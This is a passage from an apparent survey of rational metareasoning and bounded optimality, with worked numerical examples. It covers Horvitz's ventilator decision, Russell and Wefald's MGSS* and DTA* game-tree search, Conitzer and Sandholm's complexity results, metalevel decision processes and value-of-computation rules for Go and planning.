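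Horvitz and colleagues worked out the method for one decision in an intensive-care unit. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the system must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on a ventilator she doesn't need, it may take a long time to wean her off it, with a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and gets no ventilator, she runs a high risk of cardiac arrest.

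There are four possible outcomes. The utilities below are invented.

| | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| No ventilator | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability of respiratory failure, the expected utility is 0.6 + 0.2p with the ventilator and 1 − 0.8p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.4, and the system should recommend the ventilator above that threshold. The threshold rises with delay, which Horvitz and colleagues assume harms only a patient who needs the ventilator. If waiting has reduced the utility of ventilating such a patient from the 0.8 in the table to 0.5, the threshold is about 0.57.

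The system computes p from a belief network with 37 nodes. Its algorithm, bounded conditioning, fixes the values of a few nodes so that the rest of the network becomes easy to solve, and repeats this for every combination of those values. One set of five nodes has 144 combinations of values. The algorithm solves the most probable combinations first, and at every point it calculates lower and upper bounds on p from the least and the most that the unsolved combinations could contribute. On the group's computer, each combination took 12 seconds, so all 144 would take nearly half an hour. In a typical case, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds.

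With bounds of 0.5 and 0.9, every possible value of p is above the threshold of 0.4, so the system should recommend the ventilator at once.

With bounds of 0.2 and 0.8, p could fall on either side of 0.4. Horvitz and colleagues treat all values between the bounds as equally likely when nothing else is known about p. The best estimate is then 0.5, so the system recommends the ventilator. If it could finish the computation instantly, it would find p below 0.4 a third of the time, and changing its recommendation in those cases would gain 0.1 on average. The overall expected gain is therefore about 0.033. They call this the expected value of perfect computation, and no real computation of p can be worth more.

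Over the next 36 seconds the system can only halve the gap, to 0.3. The midpoint of the new range will lie between 0.35 and 0.65, and it will fall below 0.4 one time in six. Before subtracting the harm of waiting, the expected gain is about 0.004 after 36 seconds and about 0.017, half of the ceiling, after 72 seconds. The system can compare these gains with that harm and repeat the comparison as the bounds narrow.

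In trials on sample cases with estimated utilities, Horvitz and colleagues found that the estimate of p could cross the threshold well before the algorithm finished. They report that a bounding algorithm can deliver a large share of the value of perfect computation long before it reaches the exact answer. They call this work preliminary; they studied an algorithm's behaviour on a test network and did not measure patient outcomes.

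### Russell and Wefald's simplifications

The ventilator system computes one quantity and mainly has to decide how long to continue, but a game-playing program may have thousands of positions it could examine next. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat examining a position as a decision in the same sense as a move in the game. They measure its value by how much it improves the move, whereas earlier methods used substitute measures with no fixed relation to utility.

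*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarizes the ideal rule from a chapter of Russell and Wefald's later book. The program runs the computation with the highest value until every value is negative, and then takes the action that looks best. This is difficult because most computations do not lead straight to an action. A chess program that examines one position will usually examine others before it moves, and the first examination may matter only because of what it leads to. To calculate the exact value of that examination, the program would need to predict all the computations that might follow and average over them.

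Russell and Wefald made the problem manageable with several assumptions. They separated the quality of an action from the penalty for delay, and assumed that this penalty depends only on how long the computation takes. They considered computational steps one at a time, which they called a meta-greedy approach. Under the single-step assumption, they valued each step as if the program would act immediately afterwards. They also assumed that a computation directly changes only one part of the program's internal structure, which in a game means one branch of the search, and that this change affects the choice of move in a known way.

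### MGSS*

Their algorithm for games, MGSS* (for "meta-greedy" and "single-step"), searches a game tree, which branches alternately into the program's possible moves and the opponent's replies. An evaluation function, such as a formula that scores the pieces on the board, estimates the value of each leaf, or position at the end of a branch. The program then works back towards the current position, taking the highest value where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. The standard method, alpha-beta search, examines the tree down to a fixed depth but skips positions that cannot affect the result.

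MGSS* has no fixed depth. It proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the value of each legal move and note the best one, whose value is α.
2. Discard every leaf that could not change the choice of move, however much its own value changed.
3. For each remaining leaf, predict how its value would change if the program expanded it by generating and evaluating all the positions one move further on. The predictions come from statistics gathered on Othello positions.
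4. Calculate how that change would affect the value of the move at the top of the branch, with the rest of the tree held fixed. From this, find the expected gain and subtract the cost of the time.
5. Expand the leaf with the highest net value, update the tree, and go back to step 2.
6. When no leaf has a positive net value, play the move that looks best.

For a leaf below any move other than the current best, the expected gain in step 4 is:

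∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, from x = α upwards

Here p(x) is the probability density of the move's new estimated value. Values below α add nothing, because the program would keep its old choice. Suppose α is 0.5 and the new estimate for move B follows a normal distribution with an average of 0.4. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the gain is less than 0.0005. The gain rises to about 0.008 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and to about 0.040 with 0.2. Computation is worth most when the leading moves are close together and the estimates are likely to shift a lot.

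In the survey *Rational partial state-graph search*, Frank stresses that p(x) describes what the program's estimate will be after the step, which can be very different from the true value. Examining one more position in a game has little value if it would hardly change the estimate, even when the game's outcome is very uncertain.

A small tree shows how MGSS* discards leaves. Move A is worth 0.5. Move B has two possible replies, which leave the program with 0.4 and 0.6, so B is worth 0.4. Suppose expanding the first reply will change its value to 0.7 or 0.1 with equal chance. B will then be worth 0.6 or 0.1, because the opponent would choose the second reply if the first were worth 0.7. The program would switch to B only if B were worth 0.6, so the expected gain is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. Expanding the second reply gains nothing, since the opponent can still hold B to 0.4 with the first.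 If the second reply left 0.45 instead of 0.6, B could rise only to 0.45, however good the first reply turned out to be. That is less than A, so MGSS* would discard both leaves.

The abstract of the 1988 report on the first version claims only that the program "appears to rival" alpha-beta, the standard method, at Othello, given equal numbers of positions or equal time (reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Eric Wefald*). A year later, Russell and Wefald reported that MGSS* soundly beat alpha-beta while expanding significantly fewer positions, with both programs using the same evaluation function.

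Frank points out that a search algorithm that does better for a given number of positions may not do better for a given amount of time. MGSS* has to calculate the value of each step, and the time it needs grows faster than the size of the tree. He still credits Russell and Wefald with the first principled criterion for ending a search.

### Where one-step evaluation fails

Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the single-step assumption does not always hold. In the example of moves A and B, suppose A is worth 0.5 and B is estimated at 0.4. Two computations are available, and each is equally likely to raise or lower B's estimate by 0.08. After one computation, B will be estimated at 0.48 or 0.32, and A is better in both cases. Each computation therefore has zero gain on its own, and a program that evaluates single steps will play A without running either.

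With probability 1/4, both shifts are upward, B reaches 0.56, and switching to it gains 0.06. Together, the two computations are therefore worth 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015 before any deduction for the steps they use. A program can use fewer steps on average by running the computations in turn. It should stop if the first shift is downward, because B could then reach only 0.4. It will need the second computation only half the time, so it will use one and a half steps on average. The plan is worthwhile if the deduction per step is less than 0.01.

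The assumption makes a program stop too early but never too late, as long as its probabilities are right. The program can always act straight after a step, so the step is worth at least its single-step value, and it may be worth more because it can make later computations useful. In the example, if the first shift were upward, the program would run the second computation, which would gain 0.03 at a cost of 0.01, but it never runs the first.

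Such cases are common in game trees. In the small tree where the opponent's replies lead to leaves valued at 0.4 and 0.45, B can overtake A only if both values rise, so MGSS* discards both leaves. It stops searching as soon as no single leaf can change the choice, even if two together easily could. CogSci Summaries, a student website, has a summary of a 1995 paper by Russell that describes the metalevel systems of the time as myopic because they assess one computation at a time.

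One remedy is to evaluate a larger block of computation as a single step. The formula used by Horvitz and colleagues allows this because it gives the value of computing for any length of time. Suppose each 36 seconds of delay lowers the patient's expected utility by 0.006. Computing for another 36 seconds would add only 0.004, which does not justify the delay. Computing for 72 seconds would add 0.017, more than the 0.012 lost to delay, so the system should continue.

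Russell and Wefald found another remedy for problems without an opponent, such as route planning. *Do the Right Thing* (Prasangsit, 1999), which summarizes a chapter of their 1991 book of the same name, explains the reasoning behind their algorithm DTA*. Suppose the best first move leads to three partly explored routes, with estimated lengths of 10, 10.5 and 11 km, and the second-best move has an estimate of 12 km. The estimates never exceed the true lengths and can only rise as the search continues. The program should abandon the first move only if all three estimates rise above 12 km, so exploring one route cannot justify switching. DTA* starts with the route whose estimate is least likely to rise that far, usually the one with the lowest estimate. If that estimate stays below 12 km, the program has searched as little as possible, and if all three rise above 12 km, it had to explore every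 route anyway. Russell and Wefald tested the algorithm on sliding-tile puzzles, robot path planning and computer vision.

For games, the computer scientists Eric Baum and Warren Smith dropped the single-step assumption when choosing which leaves to expand. Frank describes their method as having all the advantages of MGSS* without its main faults. It still expands the leaf with the highest expected utility, but it counts what a leaf could contribute together with others. It also doesn't use normal distributions, which MGSS* could carry up the tree only by rough approximation. Like DTA*, their method avoids comparing every possible sequence of computations. The number of sequences grows very quickly, and searching for an optimal one is itself a harder problem.

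### Examining one reply at a time

MGSS* also treats the expansion of a leaf as a single step, even if the opponent has twenty replies. This can waste effort, because if the first reply is bad enough for the program, it should drop the move without examining the other nineteen, as alpha-beta does. When a position has many replies, examining a few may also give a good enough estimate. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper from about 1990 that went online much later, therefore assigns a separate value to examining each reply.

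The program then needs an estimate for a position whose replies it has examined only in part. Say the worst reply so far leaves it with a value of m, and l replies remain. Let Q(x) be the probability that a single unexamined reply leaves a value of x or less, and let M be the lowest value among all l of them. M exceeds x only if every one of those replies does, so, if their values are independent:

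P(M ≤ x) = 1 − (1 − Q(x))^l

The position's expected value is the average of the smaller of m and M. Russell uses normal distributions, but the arithmetic is simpler if each reply is equally likely to lead to any value between 0 and 1. With m = 0.4 and no replies left, the position is worth 0.4. With one reply left it is worth 0.32, and with three about 0.22, since the opponent has more chances to find something better. MGSS2, as Russell calls the new version, uses these lower figures where minimax would use 0.4.

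The program can now calculate the value of examining the next reply. Suppose one reply is left, so the position is worth 0.32, and the program's best alternative is worth 0.35. There is a 60% chance that the last reply leaves 0.4 or more, in which case the position is worth 0.4 and the program gains 0.05 by switching to it. Including the cases where the reply leaves between 0.35 and 0.4, the expected gain is about 0.031. If the best alternative were worth 0.45, the gain would be zero, because the opponent already has a reply that holds the position to 0.4. The program could then ignore the last reply, as alpha-beta would.

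A change in the value of a position deep in the tree has to pass through many other positions before it reaches the top. A higher value makes no difference if the opponent has another reply that keeps the program's result low, or if the program already has a better move. The general formula for the gain has to account for all of this, and Russell calls it "not that easy to evaluate on the fly". He therefore turns these conditions into quick tests, so that MGSS2 uses a simplified formula to calculate the gain only for positions that could still matter. The program looks up standard distributions in precomputed tables and uses only the average that restricts the change most, instead of the whole chain of averages up the tree.

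Russell tested MGSS2 against alpha-beta at Othello, using the same evaluation function for both. The games began from random positions, and the programs took turns playing black. He adjusted the assumed cost of time until MGSS2 played at least as well as alpha-beta, then compared the number of positions, or nodes, each had searched.

| Alpha-beta's depth | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Nodes, MGSS2 | Nodes, alpha-beta |
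|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 2, alpha-beta searched nearly five times as many nodes as MGSS2 for the same number of wins. At depth 6, it searched about 60 times as many and lost. The score of 6 to 2 is weak evidence that MGSS2 was the stronger player, since an equally strong player would do at least that well in eight games about one time in seven. The difference in nodes is too large to attribute to luck. But Frank's caveat applies here too, because MGSS2 does more calculation per node than alpha-beta, and the table doesn't include the time each program took.

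Some of the saving may also come from selective search alone. *Best-First Minimax Search* (1994) describes a much simpler algorithm that always expands the leaf that determines the current position's value. It does not calculate the value of a computation, and it takes about as much time per node as alpha-beta. At Othello, with an evaluation function from the same family as Russell's, it outplayed alpha-beta at moderate depths.

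## The cost of deciding what to compute

Choosing computations takes computation too. MGSS2, for example, must estimate the value of each examination before running it, and a further level that decided when to make the estimate would also take computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) describes this as an infinite regress, in which each level takes more computation than the one below.

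Good's type II rationality does not stop the regress. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe metalevel rationality as optimizing a trade-off between utility and the resources used in computing. On this reading, a metareasoning agent must still solve the perfectly rational agent's problem of finding an exact maximum, but over sequences of computations instead of actions, and there are often more sequences to compare. A program that can run any of ten computations at each of six steps has a million possible sequences, not counting plans in which later choices depend on earlier results.

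### Ways to stop the regress

A designer can fix the top level in advance. The program then uses a fixed rule to choose its computations and spends no time evaluating the rule. Russell and Wefald's single-step estimates work this way, and so does Hansen and Zilberstein's precomputed table of stopping decisions. The rule may be far from optimal, but applying it takes a small, predictable amount of computation.

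Another reply is to calculate how much time each level should get, as Eric Horvitz and John Breese did in a 1990 report, *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*. Lin and colleagues list it among the studies that rely on a known relationship between metareasoning and the reasoning it controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner has ten seconds. If it spends one second choosing its computations, it gets 1.5 times as much done in each remaining second. After two seconds of choosing, the factor is 1.8, and after three it is 1.9. Without metareasoning, the planner gets ten seconds' worth of work done. With one, two or three seconds of metareasoning, it gets the equivalent of 13.5, 14.4 or 13.3 seconds, so it should spend two. If it had only three seconds in total, it would gain nothing from metareasoning. The calculation is easy because the designer knows the factors beforehand.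 A program that had to discover them during its ten seconds would face the regress again.

Bounded optimality takes the remaining approach, which is to compare whole programs. Time spent reasoning at any level then counts only through its effect on the program's score.

### How hard the metalevel problem is

Programs need these devices only because they can't solve the metalevel problem quickly. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved that even very simple versions of the problem are hard. They argue that most metareasoning systems have to deal with at least one of them.

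In one version, the agent divides its time among several anytime algorithms. For example, a newspaper company has delivery trucks in three cities and five hours to improve their routes, and it knows exactly how much each further hour of computing would save in each city. The best plan is to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the company should spend all its time on the third city, which saves 4. It can't reach the six-hour plan by extending the five-hour one, because at least 1.5 of the 4 units come only in the last hour.

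Dividing limited time among algorithms is NP-complete even with perfect forecasts of how each will improve. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this by translating the knapsack problem, in which one picks items that reach a target total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes an algorithm that achieves nothing for as many steps as the item's weight, then improves by one unit per step up to the item's value. Choosing which algorithms to run past their unproductive start is then equivalent to choosing which items to pack. The problem would be easy if every algorithm had diminishing returns throughout, as Dean and Boddy's scheduling procedure assumes. But many algorithms need a setup phase before they improve at all, and some start improving again after they switch to a different kind of search step.

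In another version, the agent must choose one action and has time to evaluate only some of them. A robot can dig for gold at site A (probability 1/8, utility 5), for silver at B (probability 1/2, utility 3) or for copper at C (probability 1/2, utility 2), or it can stay put for a utility of 1. Tests take two units of time at A, three at B and two at C, and the robot has five. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold could be better, so it should test A next; otherwise it should test C. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding just the best first test is NP-hard in general, even if each action allows at most one test with two possible results.

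They regard their result about identifying the state of the world as the most significant. In their example, a robot stands at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, which sometimes proves that the gap is a staircase. It can drop an object and listen, which rules out either the canyon or the staircase but can't identify the gap on its own. It can also check for a way around the gap, which sometimes rules out the canyon.

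With time for one test, the robot should check whether it is indoors, for an expected utility of 1/3. With time for two, it should drop the object first and use the result to choose the second test, for an expected utility of 5/12. If it checked whether it was indoors first, it would still get only 1/3. One-step evaluation fails here too, because dropping the object is useful only for guiding the choice of the second test.

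The problem is NP-hard if the state of the world fixes the answer to every test. If a test can give different answers in the same state, as here, the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that the policies decision theory recommends are not always feasible to compute. They do not take this as an argument against metareasoning, because approximations and fast methods for special cases remain possible.

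Lin and colleagues studied an agent that at each step can either act on its current plan or let its planning algorithm run a little longer while the world changes. A drone, for instance, must stay in the air while it plans. They proved that finding the best policy for thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end, which sounds more hopeful. But the method in their proof runs the planner to the end, records every stage it passes through, and then works out when the agent should have paused. The agent already has a finished plan by then, so it no longer needs to decide how long to plan.

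### The metalevel decision process

To study good policies for choosing computations, researchers need an exact statement of what such a policy maximizes. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, a 2012 paper that went online later, state the problem as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, with known probabilities, and collects a reward at each step. In a metalevel decision process:

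- A state consists of the results of all computations so far, which determine the program's beliefs about the value of each action.
- The available moves are to run one of the computations or to stop.
- Each computation brings a reward of −c, where c is its cost. Stopping brings the expected utility of the action that looks best at that point.

If N is the number of computations that a policy runs and μᵢ is the final estimate for action i, the value of the policy is:

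E[ maxᵢ μᵢ − c·N ]

Suppose action A succeeds half the time, and the program initially treats every success rate for action B as equally likely. After simulating B with s successes and f failures, it estimates B's success rate as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This estimate starts at 1/2 and changes to 2/3 after one success or 1/3 after one failure. The program would choose B after a success and A after a failure, so one simulation raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.583. The simulation is worth running if c, the utility lost by running it, is less than 0.083.

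### When an optimal policy stops

Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal policy performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of one computation. If knowing the exact value of every action would be worth 0.1 and c is 0.001, an optimal policy performs at most 100 computations on average. An optimal policy therefore stops with probability one.

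There may still be no fixed limit on the number of simulations in a single run. Suppose A succeeds half the time, while B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each simulated success of B doubles the odds that its rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them, so the odds depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. If the utility lost to each simulation is small enough, it is optimal to continue while this difference is −1, 0 or 1. Two consecutive simulations give one success and one failure with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, whichever rate is the true one. The odds then return to their earlier value, so it is still optimal to continue. If the policy stops when the difference reaches 2 in either direction, it has about 3 chances in 10,000 of still running after 20 simulations. An optimal policy can therefore lose more utility to computation than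 the decision was worth, because past losses are no reason to stop.

In the first example, where B could have any success rate and A has a known success rate of λ, an optimal policy runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 22 for λ = 0.5 and c = 0.01. After n simulations, one more can gain at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3), which eventually falls below c and stays there. From then on, a program that considers only the value of the next simulation would stop in every state it could reach. Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal policy must then stop too. It would not be enough for the program to stop in the current state, because one-step evaluation can stop too early.

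### Why UCT optimizes the wrong quantity

Many Go programs evaluate a move by simulating games that begin with it and averaging the results, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a rule for choosing what to simulate next. At each position, UCT follows the move with the highest value of:

average result + k·√(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of simulations through the position, n is the number that used this move, and k is a constant. The second term favours moves that the program has rarely tried.

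Kocsis and Szepesvári took the rule behind UCT from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and wants the highest total winnings. Every pull of a bad machine costs the gambler money. In a search, a simulated loss uses only computing time, and simulating a bad move usually takes about as long as simulating a good one. Only the move the program finally plays affects its utility. Hay and colleagues conclude that UCT is too reluctant to explore moves with low current estimates. UCT also has no rule for stopping, because bandit algorithms assume the gambler will keep playing.

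The two problems also differ in structure. In a large class of bandit problems, the gambler can give each machine a score that depends only on its own record, and always pull the one with the highest score. No such score exists for computations in general. In an example from Hay and colleagues, action A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, action B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third action has a known value. The program can learn the exact value of A or B, but each time it does so, 0.2 is subtracted from its result. If the third action is worth 0, examining A first gives an expected net result of 1.05 and examining B first gives 1.01. If the third action is worth 1, the figures are 1.14 and 1.20, so it is better to examine B first. Examining B is more useful in this case because the program can fall back on the third action if B is worth only 0.25.

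### The blinkered policy and the Go experiments

Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, a compromise between valuing single computations and planning over all sequences of them. It applies when each computation gives information about only one action. For each action in turn, the program assumes that all future computations will concern that action, and compares it with the best current estimate among the others. It solves this smaller problem exactly, for any number of computations. It then runs the first computation of the most valuable plan, or stops if no plan's expected benefit justifies its computation.

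This policy would solve the earlier example, in which B could overtake A only after two favourable results, because both computations concern B. It would still miss any plan whose value depends on combining computations about different actions. The work grows only in proportion to the number of actions, because the small problems are solved separately.

Hay and colleagues compared policies on simulated problems with 25 actions, subtracting a penalty for computing from each policy's result. The blinkered policy did clearly better than all the others. The one-step policy soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. A bandit rule did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule.

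For Go, the program has no probabilities for the value of a move before it starts. Hay and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the value of information that holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. If the best move has an average result of a, and another move has an average of b after n simulations, the value per further simulation of that other move is at most:

(2(1 − a)/n) · exp(−1.37·(a − b)²·n)

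With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, this limit is about 0.002 after 100 simulations and about one billionth after 1,000. The program simulates the move with the highest limit, stops when all the limits are below a threshold, and saves unused simulations for later turns. Hay and colleagues apply the rule only to the choice of the program's own next move. They use UCT for the rest of the tree because simulations there have a different purpose and they had no better method to propose.

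Hay and colleagues added the rule to Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine on a 9×9 board, with 1,000 games per setting. With a threshold of one millionth, the new version beat the ordinary one at almost every simulation budget. Its best result was 64% of games, at 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was smaller with few simulations, where stopping early led to poor moves, and with many, where the saved simulations added little. The 64% result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be slightly inflated because the team chose the threshold from similar trials. The gain also comes partly from saving simulations for later turns, not only from choosing simulations better.

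### Policies learned from experience

The blinkered policy works only when each computation concerns a single action, so it can't be used for most planning problems. A program can instead learn a metalevel policy by practice. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway et al., 2017) uses the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Simulating the damage to a city is slow, so she has time for only a few simulations.

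Their method starts from two limits on the value of a computation, before costs. If decisions improve steadily with more computation, the value is at least the gain from running that computation and acting immediately, and at most the gain from perfect information. The method estimates the value as a weighted mixture:

VOC ≈ w₁·(one-step gain) + w₂·(gain from perfect information about the relevant facts) + w₃·(gain from perfect information about everything) − w₄·(cost of a computation)

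In the tornado example, the facts relevant to a simulation are those about the city it covers. The first three weights must sum to one, leaving only three numbers to choose. The program tests settings of the weights on practice problems and uses the results so far to choose the next one.

The learned policy achieved 99.1% of the optimal score on the problem that Hay and colleagues introduced. It beat the one-step policy, a neural network trained on far more problems, and a policy that always computed for as long as possible. The blinkered policy did slightly better when the penalty for each computation was very small. The method usually found good weights in fewer than ten rounds. These are small test problems, chosen so that the optimal score is known. The method also has to calculate the gains in the formula before each step, but Callaway and colleagues report that it was still worthwhile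 in the evacuation problem after they counted that time.

Learning is a version of the first reply to the regress. The designer searches over policies in advance, and the running program only evaluates a short formula.

### When metareasoning is worth having

Lin and colleagues wanted a method that needs no training beforehand. Their agent crosses a grid of 100 by 100 cells in changing winds, using a planner that keeps an upper limit on the cost of reaching the goal by each move. The limits fall as the planner runs, and the agent assumes that each limit's next fall will be no larger than its last. Suppose the limit for move A is 50 and last fell by 2, while the limit for move B is 53 and last fell by 10. If both fall by the same fraction of their last drop, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, B's limit falls below A's with probability 0.625, and the expected saving from being able to switch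 to B is about 1.6. The agent should run the planner for another round if doing so costs less than that.

They define the metareasoning gap, a measure of how much metareasoning could help, as the expected cost of following the agent's default plan divided by the expected cost under optimal metareasoning. Nobody can compute the cost under optimal metareasoning in practice, so they replace it with the cost of the best plan when thinking is free, which gives an upper limit on the gap. This limit was between 8.6 and 11.3 in worlds where the agent stayed put while it thought, and their method greatly reduced costs there. In the basic version of the windy grid, the method did better than simpler rules, even after they tuned those rules to the problem.

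In two other worlds, the wind moved the agent while it was thinking. In one, the limit on the gap was 3.8, but the method gained little because the wind usually blew the agent away from the goal while it thought. The other had more favourable winds and a limit of only 1.8, but the method did much better there because the agent could recover from a bad decision. Lin and colleagues accept that the gap at the starting point is an imperfect guide.

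They also tried to correct their method's short-sightedness by predicting several rounds of computation ahead, but this made performance worse because prediction errors accumulated. Metareasoning that is better in theory may therefore be worse in practice if the program has to predict how its own planner will behave.

### Counting choices that come later

A program that searches a tree will usually have time to think again after its first action. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates how this affects the value of the first action with two rooms, one containing two boxes and the other five. You choose a room and may then take one box. Suppose each box is equally likely to contain $100 or nothing. If you must pick a box blindly, either room is worth $50. If you can look inside all the boxes after entering, the first room is worth $75 and the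 second about $97.

An action's static value is the figure for choosing blind later, and its dynamic value is the figure for choosing later with full knowledge. Sezener and Dayan prove that the expected value of an action after any finite number of further computations lies between the two. They then choose the computation that most increases the static or dynamic value of the best action. This also values computations that leave the first action unchanged. For example, if you have already decided on the room with five boxes, a hint about which box is fullest is still worth money, but a rule that only values changes to the first action would give the hint a value of zero.

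In Sezener and Dayan's tests on trees with 128 possible endings and at most 128 simulations, the static version beat both UCT and the rule from Hay and colleagues. In a small version of peg solitaire, the static version was best with few simulations, and the dynamic version was among the best with many. Sezener and Dayan compared the methods by number of simulations, and they concede that their calculations may be worth the time only if each simulation takes a lot of computation.

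### Information gain and decision value

A common shortcut is to run the computation with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. Tuisov's *Search as Computation Allocation*, a July 2026 preprint, shows that this gain equals the computation's value for the decision, for a single step and before costs, if the program's final output is a probability forecast and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The equality fails when a search ends in a move or a route, as most searches do.

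Choosing the computation that removes the most uncertainty can work badly. Suppose a program must guess two unknown facts. The first is a fair coin toss, and a wrong guess incurs a loss of 0.01. The second is true with probability 0.1, and a wrong guess incurs a loss of 1. Learning the first fact removes one bit of uncertainty and saves 0.005 on average. Learning the second removes less than half a bit but saves 0.1, which is 20 times as much. Tuisov proves that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. Information gain gives only an upper bound on a computation's value. If the loss depends only on the facts in question and is never more than L, a computation that yields I units of information (measured with natural logarithms) is worth at most L·√(I/2).

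Tuisov also derives some familiar search rules as approximations to the value of computation. UCT results if the program values a simulation by its effect on the choice at each position it passes through, instead of on the final move, and replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate. Weighted A*, which ranks places by g + w·h, results if the program treats exploring a place as though it revealed the best route through it. This derivation requires that the program already has a route, every exploration takes the same amount of computation, and the errors in the estimated route lengths follow the same distribution everywhere. Under those conditions, the formula picks the same place as the one-step calculation and takes one multiplication and one addition to evaluate.

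## Bounded optimality

Because bounded optimality compares whole programs, a designer needs no separate standard for each level of reasoning.

### From choosing a strategy to choosing a program

Horvitz introduced the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for a system with several inference strategies. Such a system is boundedly optimal if it picks the strategy, or sequence of strategies, with the highest comprehensive value for the current problem and the available resources. In his intensive-care example, it would use simulation while the patient is stable and the simplified model when the patient starts to fail. He also considered a stored default response, which is ready almost at once but never improves. The default may have the highest net value if the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses. In this version, the strategies are already built, and the system only chooses among them,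 one problem at a time.

The revised text, which came out as a book chapter in 1989, widened the idea to an agent's performance over a period of time. Horvitz proposed to prefer the agent A with the highest value of:

Σᵢ t · fᵢ · [V_d(A, Pᵢ) + ΔV_c(A, Pᵢ)]

Here t is the length of the period, fᵢ is how often problems of type Pᵢ arise, V_d is the value of the agent's default response to such a problem, and ΔV_c is the net gain from the best computation the agent can run. Suppose a ward has 90 routine and 10 urgent cases a month, and two systems have equally good defaults. System A gains 0.10 on each routine case and nothing on urgent ones. System B gains 0.05 on each routine case and 0.40 on each urgent one. A gains 9 in total and B gains 8.5, so A is better. With 80 routine and 20 urgent cases, B is better, because it gains 12 and A gains 8.

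Horvitz doubted that bounded optimality is well defined in every setting, partly because the best decision about what to compute may change with each further level of metareasoning. Checking for optimality while the system runs would also take time away from the problem, so he expected designers to do most of the checking beforehand. Proving that an agent is optimal also requires showing that no other method could do better with the same information and resources. Where such proofs are missing, he suggested comparing an agent only with others that use the same fixed set of strategies.

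Horvitz's web page *Bounded optimality* distinguishes the goal of bounded optimality from the heuristic approaches to rationality under limited resources that Herbert Simon and James March proposed. It adds that a designer must specify which features of the hardware and software can be changed, and that each specification defines a different class of bounded optimality. For example, a designer who can only adjust a stopping rule faces a different problem from one who can rewrite the whole program.

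### The definition

The 1995 paper by Russell and Subramanian fixes the hardware and leaves the program open. They call the machine M, the set of all programs that it can run L_M, and the agent function that a program l produces on it Agent(l, M). In these symbols, the feasible agent functions are:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

The value of a program, V(l, M, **E**), is the value of its agent function, averaged over the set of possible environments **E** as in the first section. The two ideals are then:

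- Perfect rationality: f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over all agent functions f
- Bounded optimality: l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

"Argmax" means the option with the highest value. Both lines use the same utilities and probabilities and differ only in the set of options.

A bounded-optimal program always exists. As Russell explained in 2017, a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does as well as any other. Finding one can be hard. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny proportion of them play legal chess. One or more of those would score best against human grandmasters under tournament rules, but Russell and Subramanian did not identify which.

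Metalevel rationality is defined over a different set, the possible deliberations about a single decision. In an invented example, a ward's computer has room for only one treatment rule. Rule A picks the right treatment for 90% of heart patients and 40% of lung patients, while rule B does so for 60% and 80%. If 70% of patients have heart trouble and the rest have lung trouble, A is right 75% of the time and B 66%, so the bounded-optimal program uses A. Using A on lung patients is a mistake if each decision is judged separately, because B would treat them better. But a program that used the better rule for each group would not fit in memory, and the designer has to pick one program for all patients.

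The two standards agree if the designer builds a program for one decision in one situation. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that Good and Simon may have meant something broader, but in all their discussions Good and Simon seem to look for the right deliberation for each decision.

*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar choice in machine learning. An ideal predictor would give the best prediction for each input. A real learner can choose only from a limited class of models, so it looks for the one with the lowest average error, even if that model does badly on some inputs. This limit concerns what the models can express, whereas bounded optimality also covers limits on speed and memory.

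### Rules, episodes and time pressure

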